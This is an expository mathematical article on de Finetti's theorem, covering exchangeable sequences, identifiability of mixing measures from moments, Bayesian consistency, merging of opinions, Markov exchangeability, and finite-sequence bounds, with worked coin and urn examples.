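# How much data determines a latent variable that explains independent observations

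## Exchangeable observations, hidden causes and what it means to determine one

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity such that the observations are independent once its value is given. A common example is a pupil's ability, which affects whether their answers on a test are right or wrong. Statisticians usually assume that such a variable exists and then try to estimate it. Bruno de Finetti proved that one must exist if the sequence of observations is infinite and their order doesn't affect their probability. How much we can learn about it from the data depends on how many observations there are and how they are grouped.

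### A coin from a bag

Suppose a bag holds coins, half of which land heads with probability 1/4 and half with probability 3/4. Someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is and tosses it repeatedly. The first toss comes up heads with probability 1/2. If it does, the odds are three to one that the coin is the kind that favors heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

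So the tosses are dependent, although no toss affects any other. Each toss is evidence about the coin's bias, which sets the probability of heads on every toss. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the other tosses from the first one, so for that person the tosses are independent.

This makes independence an awkward starting assumption. *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and Perrone, 2021) retells de Finetti's argument that someone who assigns probabilities to strings of heads and tails cannot justify independence without already supposing that the coin has an objective bias. It is easier to defend the weaker requirement that reordering the tosses leaves the probability of a string unchanged, which expresses the belief that they are all trials of one phenomenon.

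Observations are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. For the coin from the bag, the strings HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 3/32. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first N members are exchangeable for every N. Independent tosses of a coin with a known bias are also exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent, as with the coin from the bag.

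Exchangeability also reduces how many numbers are needed to specify a distribution. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Under exchangeability, an outcome's probability depends only on its number of heads, so eleven numbers are enough for ten tosses. In general, N + 1 numbers determine the distribution of N tosses, as *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) sets out.

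### De Finetti's theorem

In the example, the latent variable is the bias of the drawn coin. A component is the distribution of one observation given one value of the latent variable, so the component for bias 3/4 puts probability 3/4 on heads and 1/4 on tails. The mixing measure G is the probability distribution of the latent variable across draws from the bag, and here it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the biases 1/4 and 3/4. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) calls G the "de Finetti measure", while Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, describe it as the prior distribution of a Bayesian who treats the tosses as independent given the probability of heads.

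Anyone who draws a coin from a bag and tosses it produces an exchangeable sequence. That direction is easy. In 1931 de Finetti proved the converse for sequences of zeros and ones: every infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin from some bag. There is exactly one G on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every N and every string of results,

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_N=x_N)=\int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{N-s}\,dG(p),$$

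where s is the number of ones in the string. To read the formula, draw a bias p from G, work out the probability of the string for a coin with that bias, and average over p. With the two kinds of coin above, the integral for HHT is ½ × (1/4)²(3/4) + ½ × (3/4)²(1/4) = 3/32. The sequence has to be infinite, since for a finite one the representation can fail.

The theorem does not establish that the latent variable causes the observations. Take an urn with one red and one blue ball. Draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat forever. This is a Pólya urn, which Fritz and colleagues give as one of the processes that the theorem covers. The urn has no fixed bias, since every draw changes its contents. Yet red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and reordering any other string also leaves its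 probability unchanged. By the theorem, the colours therefore have the same distribution as tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn beforehand, in this case uniformly between 0 and 1. (The integral for two reds and a blue is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.) The latent variable is real, since it is the fraction of red draws in the long run. But the draws cannot show whether anything in the world set that fraction in advance, because both mechanisms give every string the same probability.

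Coins have only two outcomes. De Finetti extended the result to real-valued observations in 1937, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage carried it much further in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products* (1955), to observations in any compact Hausdorff space, a technical class that includes finite sets and closed, bounded intervals. One number is then no longer enough for the latent variable. It becomes a whole distribution Q over possible observations (for a die, six probabilities), and G becomes a distribution over such distributions:

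$$P(X_1\in A_1,\dots,X_N\in A_N)=\int \prod_{n=1}^{N} Q(A_n)\,dG(Q).$$

G is again unique. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) notes that the theorem can fail on spaces that are not complete, roughly those with points missing. It holds on the spaces that statisticians ordinarily use.

### N observations give N moments

Uniqueness comes from the moments of G. The kth moment is the average of the kth power of the bias,

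$$m_k=\int_0^1 p^{\,k}\,dG(p).$$

For the bag with biases 1/4 and 3/4, m₁ is 1/2 and m₂ is (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16. For a string of k heads, the right-hand side of de Finetti's formula is m_k, so the kth moment is the probability that k tosses all come up heads.

With N tosses of each coin, the exact distribution of the results gives m₁ to m_N and no other information about G. The probability of any string with s heads is the average of p^s(1 − p)^(N−s), which expands into powers of p no higher than the Nth. For two tosses, HH has probability m₂, HT and TH have m₁ − m₂ each, and TT has 1 − 2m₁ + m₂. Two bags with the same first N moments therefore produce the same distribution of results over N tosses.

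A bag in which every coin is fair has the same m₁ = 1/2 as the bag above, so tossing each coin once gives half heads on average in either case and cannot distinguish the bags. Tossing each coin twice can, because m₂ is 5/16 for the mixed bag and 1/4 for the fair one. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes the reverse inference, from tosses to biases. If HH, HT, TH and TT each turn up on about a quarter of a very large number of coins, almost all the coins must be almost fair, because any substantial spread in the biases would produce a surplus of matching pairs.

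Three tosses per coin also cannot always determine the distribution of biases. *On rigidity of infinite exchangeable sequences* (Newman, 2026) compares a bag of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a bag holding equal numbers of two kinds of coin, with biases of about 0.211 and 0.789. The first three moments of both distributions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so no matter how many coins are tossed three times each, the results cannot show whether the bag held two kinds of coin or a continuum. The fourth moments differ slightly, at 1/5 for the even spread and 7/36 for the two kinds.

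The law of an infinite sequence gives every moment of G, and a distribution on a bounded interval is uniquely determined by its moments. Kirsch (2018) sketches the reason in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval arbitrarily closely, so the moments fix the average of every continuous function under G, and two different distributions cannot agree on all of those averages. The uniqueness in de Finetti's theorem therefore assumes that the law of the whole infinite sequence is known, as does Hewitt and Savage's version.

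For shorter stretches, the relevant notion is identifiability. G is identifiable if the exact distribution of the observations determines it uniquely among a stated class of rivals. Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, express this as a one-to-one map from mixing measures to distributions of the data. Whether G is identifiable depends on the class of rivals. If we consider only bags in which all coins share one bias, a single toss per coin identifies G, because m₁ is that bias. If we allow every conceivable bag, three tosses per coin are not enough to identify Newman's bag with two kinds of coin. A claim that a latent variable "is identifiable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rivals and N, and the N that suffices varies from case to case.

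### Four questions and two kinds of data

The theorem guarantees that a latent variable exists for any infinite exchangeable sequence, so the only open question is whether a given sequence is exchangeable.

The law of the whole sequence determines the mixing measure uniquely. For a fixed N, whether the measure is unique depends on G and on the rivals considered. This uniqueness concerns only the distribution over components. Many other variables would also make the tosses independent, such as the bias together with the year in which the mint struck the coin, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. Recording odds instead of probabilities changes only the components' labels.

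With unlimited tosses of one coin, an observer can learn the value of the latent variable in that run, because the fraction of heads converges to the coin's bias with probability one. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) include this convergence in their statement of the theorem in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*. But someone who tosses one coin a million times learns its bias very well and still has only a single draw from G, so the other coins in the bag could have almost any biases.

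Existence and identifiability are claims about exact probabilities, which we never know. With a finite sample, we also need to ask how accurate an estimate can be, because a mixing measure can be identifiable and still be impossible to estimate accurately from any realistic amount of data.

The answers to the last two questions depend on how the observations are collected. A group is a set of observations that share one value of the latent variable, such as the tosses of a single coin. N is the number of observations per group and M is the number of groups. Tian and colleagues describe records of whether each of a million people had the flu in each of the past five years, so N = 5 and M = 1,000,000. Five records are too few to estimate any one person's risk accurately, but a million people are enough to give a good estimate of the first five moments of the risk across the population.

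| | N fixed | N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| **One group (M = 1)** | a rough estimate of one bias | the bias in this run, but not G |
| **M grows without limit** | the first N moments of G | G itself |

Increasing M gives more precise estimates of the moments that can already be estimated, but only a larger N makes further moments estimable. Once N is large enough to identify G, it doesn't need to grow. Wei and Nguyen (2020) make this point in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* for G with a known, finite number of hidden types. The estimate converges to the true G only if the number of groups, M, goes to infinity, but the length of each group, N, can stay fixed.

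### Measuring how far apart two answers are

We need one measure of accuracy for the observations and another for G. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For Newman's two bags, with four tosses per coin, that event is "one head or three heads", which has probability 4/9 for the two kinds of coin and 2/5 for the even spread. The total variation distance between the distributions of results is therefore 4/9 − 2/5, or about 0.044. Some papers, including *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024), define the distance as twice this number, so bounds that use different definitions need converting before they can be compared.

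Total variation is a poor measure of error in G itself. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show why with a bag of fair coins. One estimate puts all the biases at 0.45, and another puts half of them at 0 and half at 1. The first estimate is nearly right and the second is far off, but both are at total variation distance 1 from the truth because neither places any weight at exactly 0.5.

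Vinayak and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.05 for the good estimate and 0.5 for the bad one. For Newman's bags it is about 0.128, achieved by moving the lower half of the even spread to 0.211 and the upper half to 0.789.

An error of 0.128 in the biases is large by most standards, but it is undetectable in the observations with three tosses per coin. With four tosses per coin, it produces the gap of 0.044, which reaches two standard errors only after about 500 coins.

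## One coin tossed many times

Suppose someone can toss a single coin as often as they like. Before the first toss, they consider every bias p between 0 and 1 equally likely, so their mixing measure G is uniform. After N tosses with s heads, Bayes' rule gives p a posterior density proportional to p^s(1 − p)^(N−s). The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of that density, (s + 1)/(N + 2).

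After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior has mean 61/102, or about 0.598, and standard deviation 0.048. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the mean is 0.600 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), so it shrinks by a factor of ten when the number of tosses grows by a factor of a hundred.

This depends little on the prior being uniform. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) covers dice with any finite number of sides. It shows that if a prior puts enough weight on every reasonable set of probabilities, the posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies for every sequence of results.

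A prior with gaps can keep the posterior from reaching the true bias. Someone who is sure that the coin came from the bag with biases 1/4 and 3/4 can only weigh one kind against the other. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives the odds for the heads-favoring kind as 3 to the power 2s − N for s heads in N tosses, which for 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 3.5 billion to one. If the true bias is 0.6, this person grows more and more certain of 3/4 and keeps overestimating the chance of heads. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) states that, for a coin, the posterior closes in on the true bias if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around it.

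### Why the frequency settles down

The convergence of the frequency follows from exchangeability alone. In an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, every toss has the same variance v and every pair of tosses has the same covariance c. Let F_N be the fraction of heads in the first N tosses. For any L larger than N, expanding the square gives

$$E\big[(F_N-F_L)^2\big]=(v-c)\left(\frac1N-\frac1L\right).$$

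The right-hand side is at most (v − c)/N however large L is, so when N is large, later fractions stay close to F_N on average, and the sequence of fractions converges in mean square. For uniform G, v is 1/4 and c is 1/12, so the typical gap between the fractions after 100 and 10,000 tosses is about 0.04. By de Finetti's representation, the fraction also converges with probability one, because the law of large numbers applies whatever the coin's bias is.

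If many people each draw a coin from the same bag and toss it N times, the distribution of their fractions of heads approaches G as N grows. Mijoule, Peccati and Swan (2016), in *On the rate of convergence in de Finetti's representation theorem*, bound the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For any G, it is at least A/N and at most √(A/N), where A is the average of p(1 − p) under G. If G has a smooth density that is not too steep, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For uniform G, their constants place it between 1/(6N) and about 1.9/N, and direct calculation gives very nearly 1/(3N), or 0.0033 for 100 tosses.

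If every coin in the bag is fair, G is a single point and the distance shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N. After 100 tosses it is still 0.04. Mijoule and colleagues also construct a G for every rate between this one and the faster one.

The bag with every possible bias has the smaller error because the errors of its individual coins largely cancel. After 100 tosses, the fraction of heads for a coin from this uniform bag differs from the coin's bias by about 0.03 on average, not much less than the 0.04 for a fair coin. But for each coin whose fraction is too high, there is a slightly more heads-prone coin whose fraction is too low, and swapping the two leaves the overall distribution almost unchanged. This cancellation can't happen in a bag of identical coins.

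### One run is one draw from the bag

The person with a single coin sees only one of those fractions. Suppose two bags each hold a mix of coins with bias 1/4 and 3/4. Half the coins in the first bag have bias 3/4, but only a tenth of those in the second do. Someone draws a coin from one of the bags and tosses it forever, and the fraction of heads settles at 3/4. Such coins are five times as common in the first bag, so the evidence favors that bag by five to one. Once the bias is clear, further tosses don't change the odds.

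The same happens with continuous distributions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with code, compares two densities for a coin's bias p, 8(1 − p)⁷ and 8p⁷. The lecture treats them as the priors of two observers, but they can equally describe two bags of coins, one mostly tails-favoring and the other mostly heads-favoring. As the tosses accumulate, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second density converges to (p/(1 − p))⁷, where p is now the long-run fraction of heads. For a coin with bias 0.65, that limit is about 76. In the lecture's simulated run, the ratio was about 59 after 600 tosses, and unlimited further tosses would only bring it to about 76.

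An endless run of tosses rules out some bags. If the fraction of heads converges to 0.6, the coin did not come from a bag with only the biases 1/4 and 3/4. But the run gives only limited evidence for choosing among bags that could easily have supplied a coin of bias 0.6.

### When two people's forecasts merge

The two densities can again represent the opinions of two observers. One gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/9, and the other gives it 8/9. After both watch 600 tosses of the coin with bias 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.011.

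Forecasts for the entire future converge more slowly. QuantEcon computes the total variation distance between them over all events in the infinite sequence of future tosses. The distance falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses. Since it shrinks roughly as 5.85/√N, reaching 0.05 takes about 14,000 tosses.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem, which does not require exchangeability, in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, as both people see the same data, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future sequence shrinks to zero with probability one under Q.

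The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben gives a fair coin probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over all biases. Ben excludes nothing that Ann thinks possible, so Ann is certain that Ben's forecasts will approach hers. But Ben thinks there is an even chance that the coin is biased, in which case Ann will never find out.

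If two people each rule out what the other believes, more data won't make them agree. In QuantEcon's example, one observer is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75. However many tosses they see, their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart, and their forecasts for the whole future stay at distance 1.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary. If it fails, there is a sequence of events whose probabilities shrink to zero under P but stay above some positive number under Q. Suppose the forecasts merged anyway. After some number of tosses, the two people would almost agree about every event in the sequence, on nearly all strings, weighted by their probability under Q. There are only finitely many strings of that length, so P's probabilities for the events still shrink to zero after each of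 them. Q's probabilities would then have to become small too, which contradicts the assumption that they stay above a positive number.

Two observers can agree with each other and still disagree with someone who knows the coin's bias. Both observers of the 0.65 coin have smooth priors, so each gives probability zero to the long-run fraction being exactly 0.65, while someone who knew the bias would give it probability one. The distance between that person's forecast of the whole future and either observer's therefore stays at 1, even though both observers' forecasts for the next toss converge to 0.65. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, distinguish Blackwell and Dubins's merging from the weaker kind that Kalai and Lehrer proposed in 1994, which concerns only the next observation. Someone learning about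 a coin from a smooth prior can achieve only the weaker kind from a single run.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. Ann's certainty that Ben will come to agree with her is not evidence that the coin is fair.

### Latent variables with infinitely many dimensions

A coin's bias is one number, and the posterior converges to it under any prior that gives positive probability to every interval of possible values. This guarantee can fail for a die with a side for every positive integer, whose latent variable is an infinite list of probabilities. Diaconis and Freedman describe a prior that Freedman constructed for such a die in 1963. The true distribution is geometric, meaning that each side is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. The prior gives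 positive probability to every neighborhood of the true distribution, yet as the rolls accumulate, the posterior converges with probability one to a different geometric distribution.

This is possible because a neighborhood restricts only finitely many sides, and only to within some tolerance. The weight that a prior puts near the truth can therefore fall on distributions that are badly wrong about the rare sides. A long enough series of rolls will turn up those sides, and then those distributions fit the data worse than some that are further from the truth. Freedman showed in 1965 that learning typically fails, in the topological sense that the combinations of prior and true distribution for which it succeeds form a negligible set.

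Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore built an example from priors that practicing Bayesians had suggested. Someone repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with errors whose distribution is symmetric but otherwise unknown. The quantity gets a normal prior, and the error distribution gets a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never settles but stays near one or the other of two wrong values, equally far above and below the truth. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the right answer. In a comment printed with their paper, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior. He argued that it was a poor choice because it gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than every model with independent draws does.

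Barron may be right about that prior, but other priors have the same problem. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) start with a prior over distributions on the integers whose estimates converge to the true distribution, whatever it is. They show that mixing in a lump of probability on a single distribution can prevent this convergence. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) study a regression problem where the outcome may depend on any number of yes-or-no characteristics. They find that estimates always converge to the true function under one family of normal priors, but usually do not under flat priors.

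Reliable priors exist for the infinite die. One way to build one is to treat the total probability as a stick, break off a random fraction for side 1, then a random fraction of what remains for side 2, and so on. Under mild conditions on these fractions, the posterior converges to the true distribution, whatever it is. Priors of this kind can also approximate any prior as closely as desired.

Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that every prior gives probability one to the set of latent values that someone using it would eventually learn, so nobody expects their own prior to fail. Diaconis and Freedman accept that this is enough reassurance for someone who really holds a sharp prior. But most people choose the details of their prior for convenience, and a set of values that has probability zero under one prior can be large under another. Diaconis and Freedman also restate the problem without mentioning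 a true value. Under certain conditions, someone using a prior would learn the latent value, whatever it is, if and only if everyone with a different prior is sure that their forecasts will merge with that person's, in a weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins's.

### The string 0101010101

So far every observer has assumed exchangeability. Suppose the results are 0101010101, with 1 for heads. Half are heads, so with a uniform prior the posterior is centred on 1/2 and the forecast for the next toss is 1/2. After 10,000 tosses in this pattern, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.005, just as for a fair coin, and the forecast would still be 1/2, although most people would by then be confident that the next result is 0.

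The posterior for the bias depends only on the number of heads, so the alternating pattern doesn't affect it. The order can still be evidence against exchangeability. Under any exchangeable distribution, the 252 arrangements of five heads and five tails are equally likely, and only two of them alternate perfectly. A string of ten tosses with five heads therefore alternates perfectly with probability 1/126, whatever the prior for the bias.

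A weaker symmetry allows such patterns. Under Markov exchangeability, two strings have the same probability if they start with the same digit and have the same transition counts (how often 0 follows 0, 1 follows 0, and so on). The strings 00101 and 01001 must be equally likely, but 0101010101 and 0000011111 need not be. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call this partial exchangeability and prove the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem. A recurrent process (one that keeps returning to its starting state) has this symmetry if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains, in each of which the chance of each result depends only on the one before.

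For a string of zeros and ones, the latent variable now consists of two transition probabilities, a for moving from 0 to 1 and b for moving from 1 to 0. With independent uniform priors on a and b, the posterior mean is 6/7 for a, because all five moves from 0 went to 1, and 5/6 for b, because all four moves from 1 went to 0. The string ends in 1, so the model forecasts that the next digit will be 0 with probability 5/6. If the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this Markov model gives the string probability 1/60, against 1/2,772 for the model with one unknown bias. The ten results therefore favor the Markov model by about 46 to one.

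Both observers have learned something true. The long-run fraction of ones in such a chain is a/(a + b), so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate that it is one half. The fraction alone isn't enough to recover the transition probabilities, because every pair with a = b gives one half, including a = b = 1/2 for a fair coin and a = b = 1 for perfect alternation. The symmetry an observer assumes therefore determines which latent variable they can find. An observer who assumes that order doesn't matter can't learn the transition probabilities, however much data they have.

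Markov exchangeability can also miss patterns, such as a result that depends on the previous two. Stationarity is an even weaker assumption, since it requires only that shifting the whole sequence in time leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* notes that de Finetti's theorem is a special case of the decomposition of stationary processes into ergodic ones, which are roughly those that aren't mixtures of other stationary processes. Under stationarity, the latent variable is the law of a whole process, which is much harder to learn than one or two numbers.

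### Whether the bias is real

Diaconis and Freedman divide Bayesians into two groups. "Classical" Bayesians such as Laplace hold that the coin has a true but unknown bias, which is part of an objective probability model. Subjectivists such as de Finetti and Savage hold that probabilities are degrees of belief and that there are no objective models. They treat the bias as a way to organize opinions about tosses. Diaconis himself was a subjectivist, and Freedman was a former classical Bayesian.

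The best argument for an objective bias is that tossing the coin brings different observers' forecasts closer together. The two observers above began with forecasts of 1/9 and 8/9, and both ended near 0.65. With a differently weighted coin, they would have ended near some other number. Something about the coin and the way it is tossed seems to account for this, and "bias" is a natural name for it.

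A subjectivist can answer that the observers agree because they share the assumption of exchangeability. Both judged the order of the tosses irrelevant, and neither prior gave zero probability to any range of values, so both estimates had to approach the observed fraction. On this view, the fraction is a fact about the tosses, and no further property is needed behind it. This explains the agreement well but is less satisfying about the coin. It gives no reason why the fraction in the first 10,000 tosses should recur in the next 10,000, because assuming exchangeability leads the observers to expect that result but doesn't cause it.

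The strongest argument for the subjectivist view is that it assumes less. De Finetti's formula restates a set of opinions about sequences of results in terms of a bias, and the bias adds no predictions to those opinions. For example, a Pólya urn has no fixed bias, yet its sequences of draws have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias.

A defender of objective chance can reply that the two mechanisms behave differently when restarted. If the same coin is tossed again tomorrow, the fraction of heads will converge to the same number as today, whereas if the urn starts again with one red and one blue ball, the fraction of red draws will converge to a new number, independent of the old one. So the coin had a lasting property during the first run that the urn lacked, even though the first run could not reveal this.

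The subjectivist can accommodate this by forming opinions about both days' results together. The coin's tosses are all exchangeable across the two days, whereas the urn's draws are exchangeable only within each day. The difference between a lasting bias and a temporary one is then a difference in symmetry, and a second run can provide evidence about which symmetry holds.

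## Draws from a finite urn

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, as two draws from an urn show. Suppose the urn holds one red and one blue ball, and we draw both at random without replacement. With 1 for red and 0 for blue, the result is (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/2. Swapping the draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But as Diaconis pointed out in 1977, picking a coin at random from a bag and flipping it twice can't produce these probabilities, whatever the biases of the coins in the bag.

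Suppose such a bag existed, with mixing measure G. The first moment of G, m₁, would be the probability of red on one draw, 1/2, and the second moment, m₂, would be the probability of two reds, 0. The variance of the bias would then be m₂ − m₁² = −1/4, but a variance cannot be negative. The same contradiction appears without moments, since every coin in the bag would have to land blue every time, because two reds never occur, and red every time, because two blues never occur.

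The same argument excludes many other sequences. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, note that in any mixture of independent draws, the covariance between two draws equals the variance of the latent mean. For coins, this is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)=m_2-m_1^2=\operatorname{Var}(p)\ge 0.$$

Taking a red ball out of an urn makes the next draw less likely to be red, so the covariance between draws is negative whenever the urn holds both colours. A Pólya urn instead gains a ball of the colour drawn, so its covariance is positive.

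### Mixtures with negative weights

Kerns and Székely keep de Finetti's formula by allowing G to have negative weights. For Diaconis's pair, they put weight 2 on a fair coin and −1/2 on each of two other coins, one that always lands red and one that always lands blue. The weights add to 1. The probability of two reds is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, and the probability of red then blue is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, as required.

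They prove that every finite exchangeable sequence has a signed mixing measure of this kind, whatever the observations are. Edwin Jaynes had proved this for zeros and ones in 1986. Dellacherie and Meyer had earlier sketched a proof for real numbers, but said they would not use the result.

Kerns and Székely applied signed mixtures to physics. No two electrons can occupy the same state. If n electrons are spread over d states and all allowed arrangements are equally likely, their states have the same distribution as n draws without replacement from an urn of d differently marked balls. Physicists had already derived the statistics of photons from an ordinary mixture of independent particles. Electrons have no such mixture because their states are negatively correlated, but a signed mixture gives their distribution.

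The negative weights make G hard to interpret because they can't be the shares of different coins in a bag. The weights also aren't unique, since Diaconis's pair can be reproduced with weight 5 on a fair coin and −2 on each of the coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4. Kerns and Székely admit that they may have "traded one conceptual difficulty for another", and they offer no physical interpretation of the weights. A signed mixing measure is useful for calculation, but it isn't evidence of a hidden quantity with those values.

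### What the whole sequence determines

An exact theorem with positive weights holds if we replace the coins with urns. Every exchangeable sequence of length n has the same distribution as choosing an urn of n balls at random and then emptying it one ball at a time. The sequence's distribution determines the probability of each urn.

For two colours, the proof uses n + 1 possible urns, holding from 0 to n red balls. Exchangeability makes all sequences with r reds equally likely, and so does drawing every ball from the urn with r reds. No other urn can produce these sequences, so the weight of the urn with r reds must equal the probability that the whole sequence has r reds.

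With more than two colours, the number of reds is replaced by a histogram, which counts how often each value occurs. In *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, Rougier (2015) writes the probability of a sequence as the probability of its histogram divided by the number of sequences that share it. Ten rolls of a die have 60,466,176 possible sequences but only 3,003 histograms.

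So the law of a finite exchangeable sequence determines the distribution of the urn's composition. Unlike a coin's bias, the composition can be learned exactly from finitely many observations, by emptying the urn. It also differs from a bias in that the draws are not independent given the composition, so it is not a latent variable in the sense used so far. If five of ten balls are red, for example, drawing a red one first lowers the chance of a second red from 1/2 to 4/9.

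People usually see only part of a population, but they can still make forecasts without positing a latent bias. If h of N draws had a certain colour, Rougier's rule gives that colour probability (h + 1)/(N + c) on the next draw, where c is the number of colours. For two colours, a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives the same forecast.

The rule's accuracy depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. The next draw can lead to any of c histograms. Suppose the forecaster originally considered the most probable of these at most 1 + β times as probable as the least probable. Rougier proves that the total variation distance between the rule's forecast and the forecaster's exact one is then at most β/2, so a ratio of 1.2 guarantees an error of at most 0.1. For Diaconis's pair, β is infinite, and after one red the rule assigns probability 2/3 to a second red, which is impossible.

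### How far a sequence can be extended

Diaconis's pair cannot be the first two members of an exchangeable sequence of length three. With only two colours, at least two of any three draws must match. By exchangeability, each of the three pairs of draws is equally likely to match, so each matches with probability at least 1/3, whereas the two draws in Diaconis's pair match with probability 0.

The correlation ρ between two draws gives a general limit. If each draw has variance σ², the sum of n draws has variance nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This can't be negative, so

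$$\rho\ge-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

A correlation of −0.01 therefore rules out any extension beyond 101 draws. Kerns and Székely give a limit of 100 because they assume that the sum has strictly positive variance. Drawing every ball from an urn of 101 gives a correlation of exactly −0.01 and a total number of reds with zero variance. An infinite sequence requires a correlation of at least zero.

A nonnegative correlation is also sufficient for two draws with two possible values, but not for longer sequences. Suppose half of all urns hold three blue balls and the other half hold two reds and a blue. The draws have a correlation of 1/4, but three reds never occur. A bag of coins that never gives three reds can hold only coins that always land blue. Those coins never give two reds, but the urns sometimes do. So no bag of coins fits this sequence, and it has no infinite exchangeable extension.

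Such failures are common. If we pick the probabilities of 0, 1, …, N reds uniformly from all possible combinations, the share that some bag of coins can reproduce is two thirds for N = 2, 30% for N = 3, 9% for N = 4 and 2% for N = 5. The blog post *deFinetti's Theorem Part II* notes how quickly this share goes to zero.

Someone who assumes that a latent bias exists therefore also assumes that the sequence could continue indefinitely, beyond the observations they will see, without losing its symmetry. That is plausible for coin tosses but less obvious for the pupils in one class, or for the examples that fit into the text a language model can read at once.

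### Putting the balls back

A sequence that extends far enough, though not forever, is still close to a mixture of independent draws. Comparing draws from an urn with and without replacement shows how close. With replacement, the draws are independent, and the probability of red on each draw is the fraction of red balls in the urn.

An urn holds ten balls, five of them red, and we draw two. The probability that both are red is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 without replacement and 1/4 with it. The two procedures differ most in the probability of drawing exactly one red ball, which is 5/9 without replacement and 1/2 with it. The total variation distance is the difference between these last two probabilities, 1/18, or about 0.056.

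Carlier, Friesecke and Vögler (2021), in *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation*, give an exact formula for the difference for any number of draws. For two draws from an urn of n balls with a fraction p of reds, it reduces to

$$P(\text{two reds})=\frac{n}{n-1}\,p^2-\frac{1}{n-1}\,p.$$

The subtracted term removes the cases in which the same ball would come up twice. This is also a signed mixture. For the urn of ten, the fair coin has weight 10/9 and the two one-sided coins have weight −1/18 each. For n = 2, the weights are those Kerns and Székely found for Diaconis's pair. As the urn grows, the negative weights approach zero.

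For a general bound, number the n balls and make k draws with replacement. Given that no ball comes up twice, the numbers drawn have the same distribution as in k draws without replacement. So the probability of any event differs between the two procedures by at most the chance of a repeat. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same ball with probability 1/n, so the chance of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

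The step from one urn to any exchangeable sequence is to average. The first k members of a sequence of length n are draws without replacement from a randomly chosen urn. Replacing the balls in every urn gives a mixture of independent draws, whose mixing measure is the distribution of the urn's fractions. Averaging over urns can't increase the distance. If P_k is the law of the first k observations and M_k is the mixture, then

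$$\mathrm{TV}(P_k,M_k)\le\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved this finite de Finetti theorem in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), along with a second bound for observations with c possible values. Their bounds are k(k − 1)/n and 2ck/n because their distance is twice the total variation distance used here. Tang's *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) gives the same bounds in the distance used here, as k(k − 1)/(2n) and ck/n.

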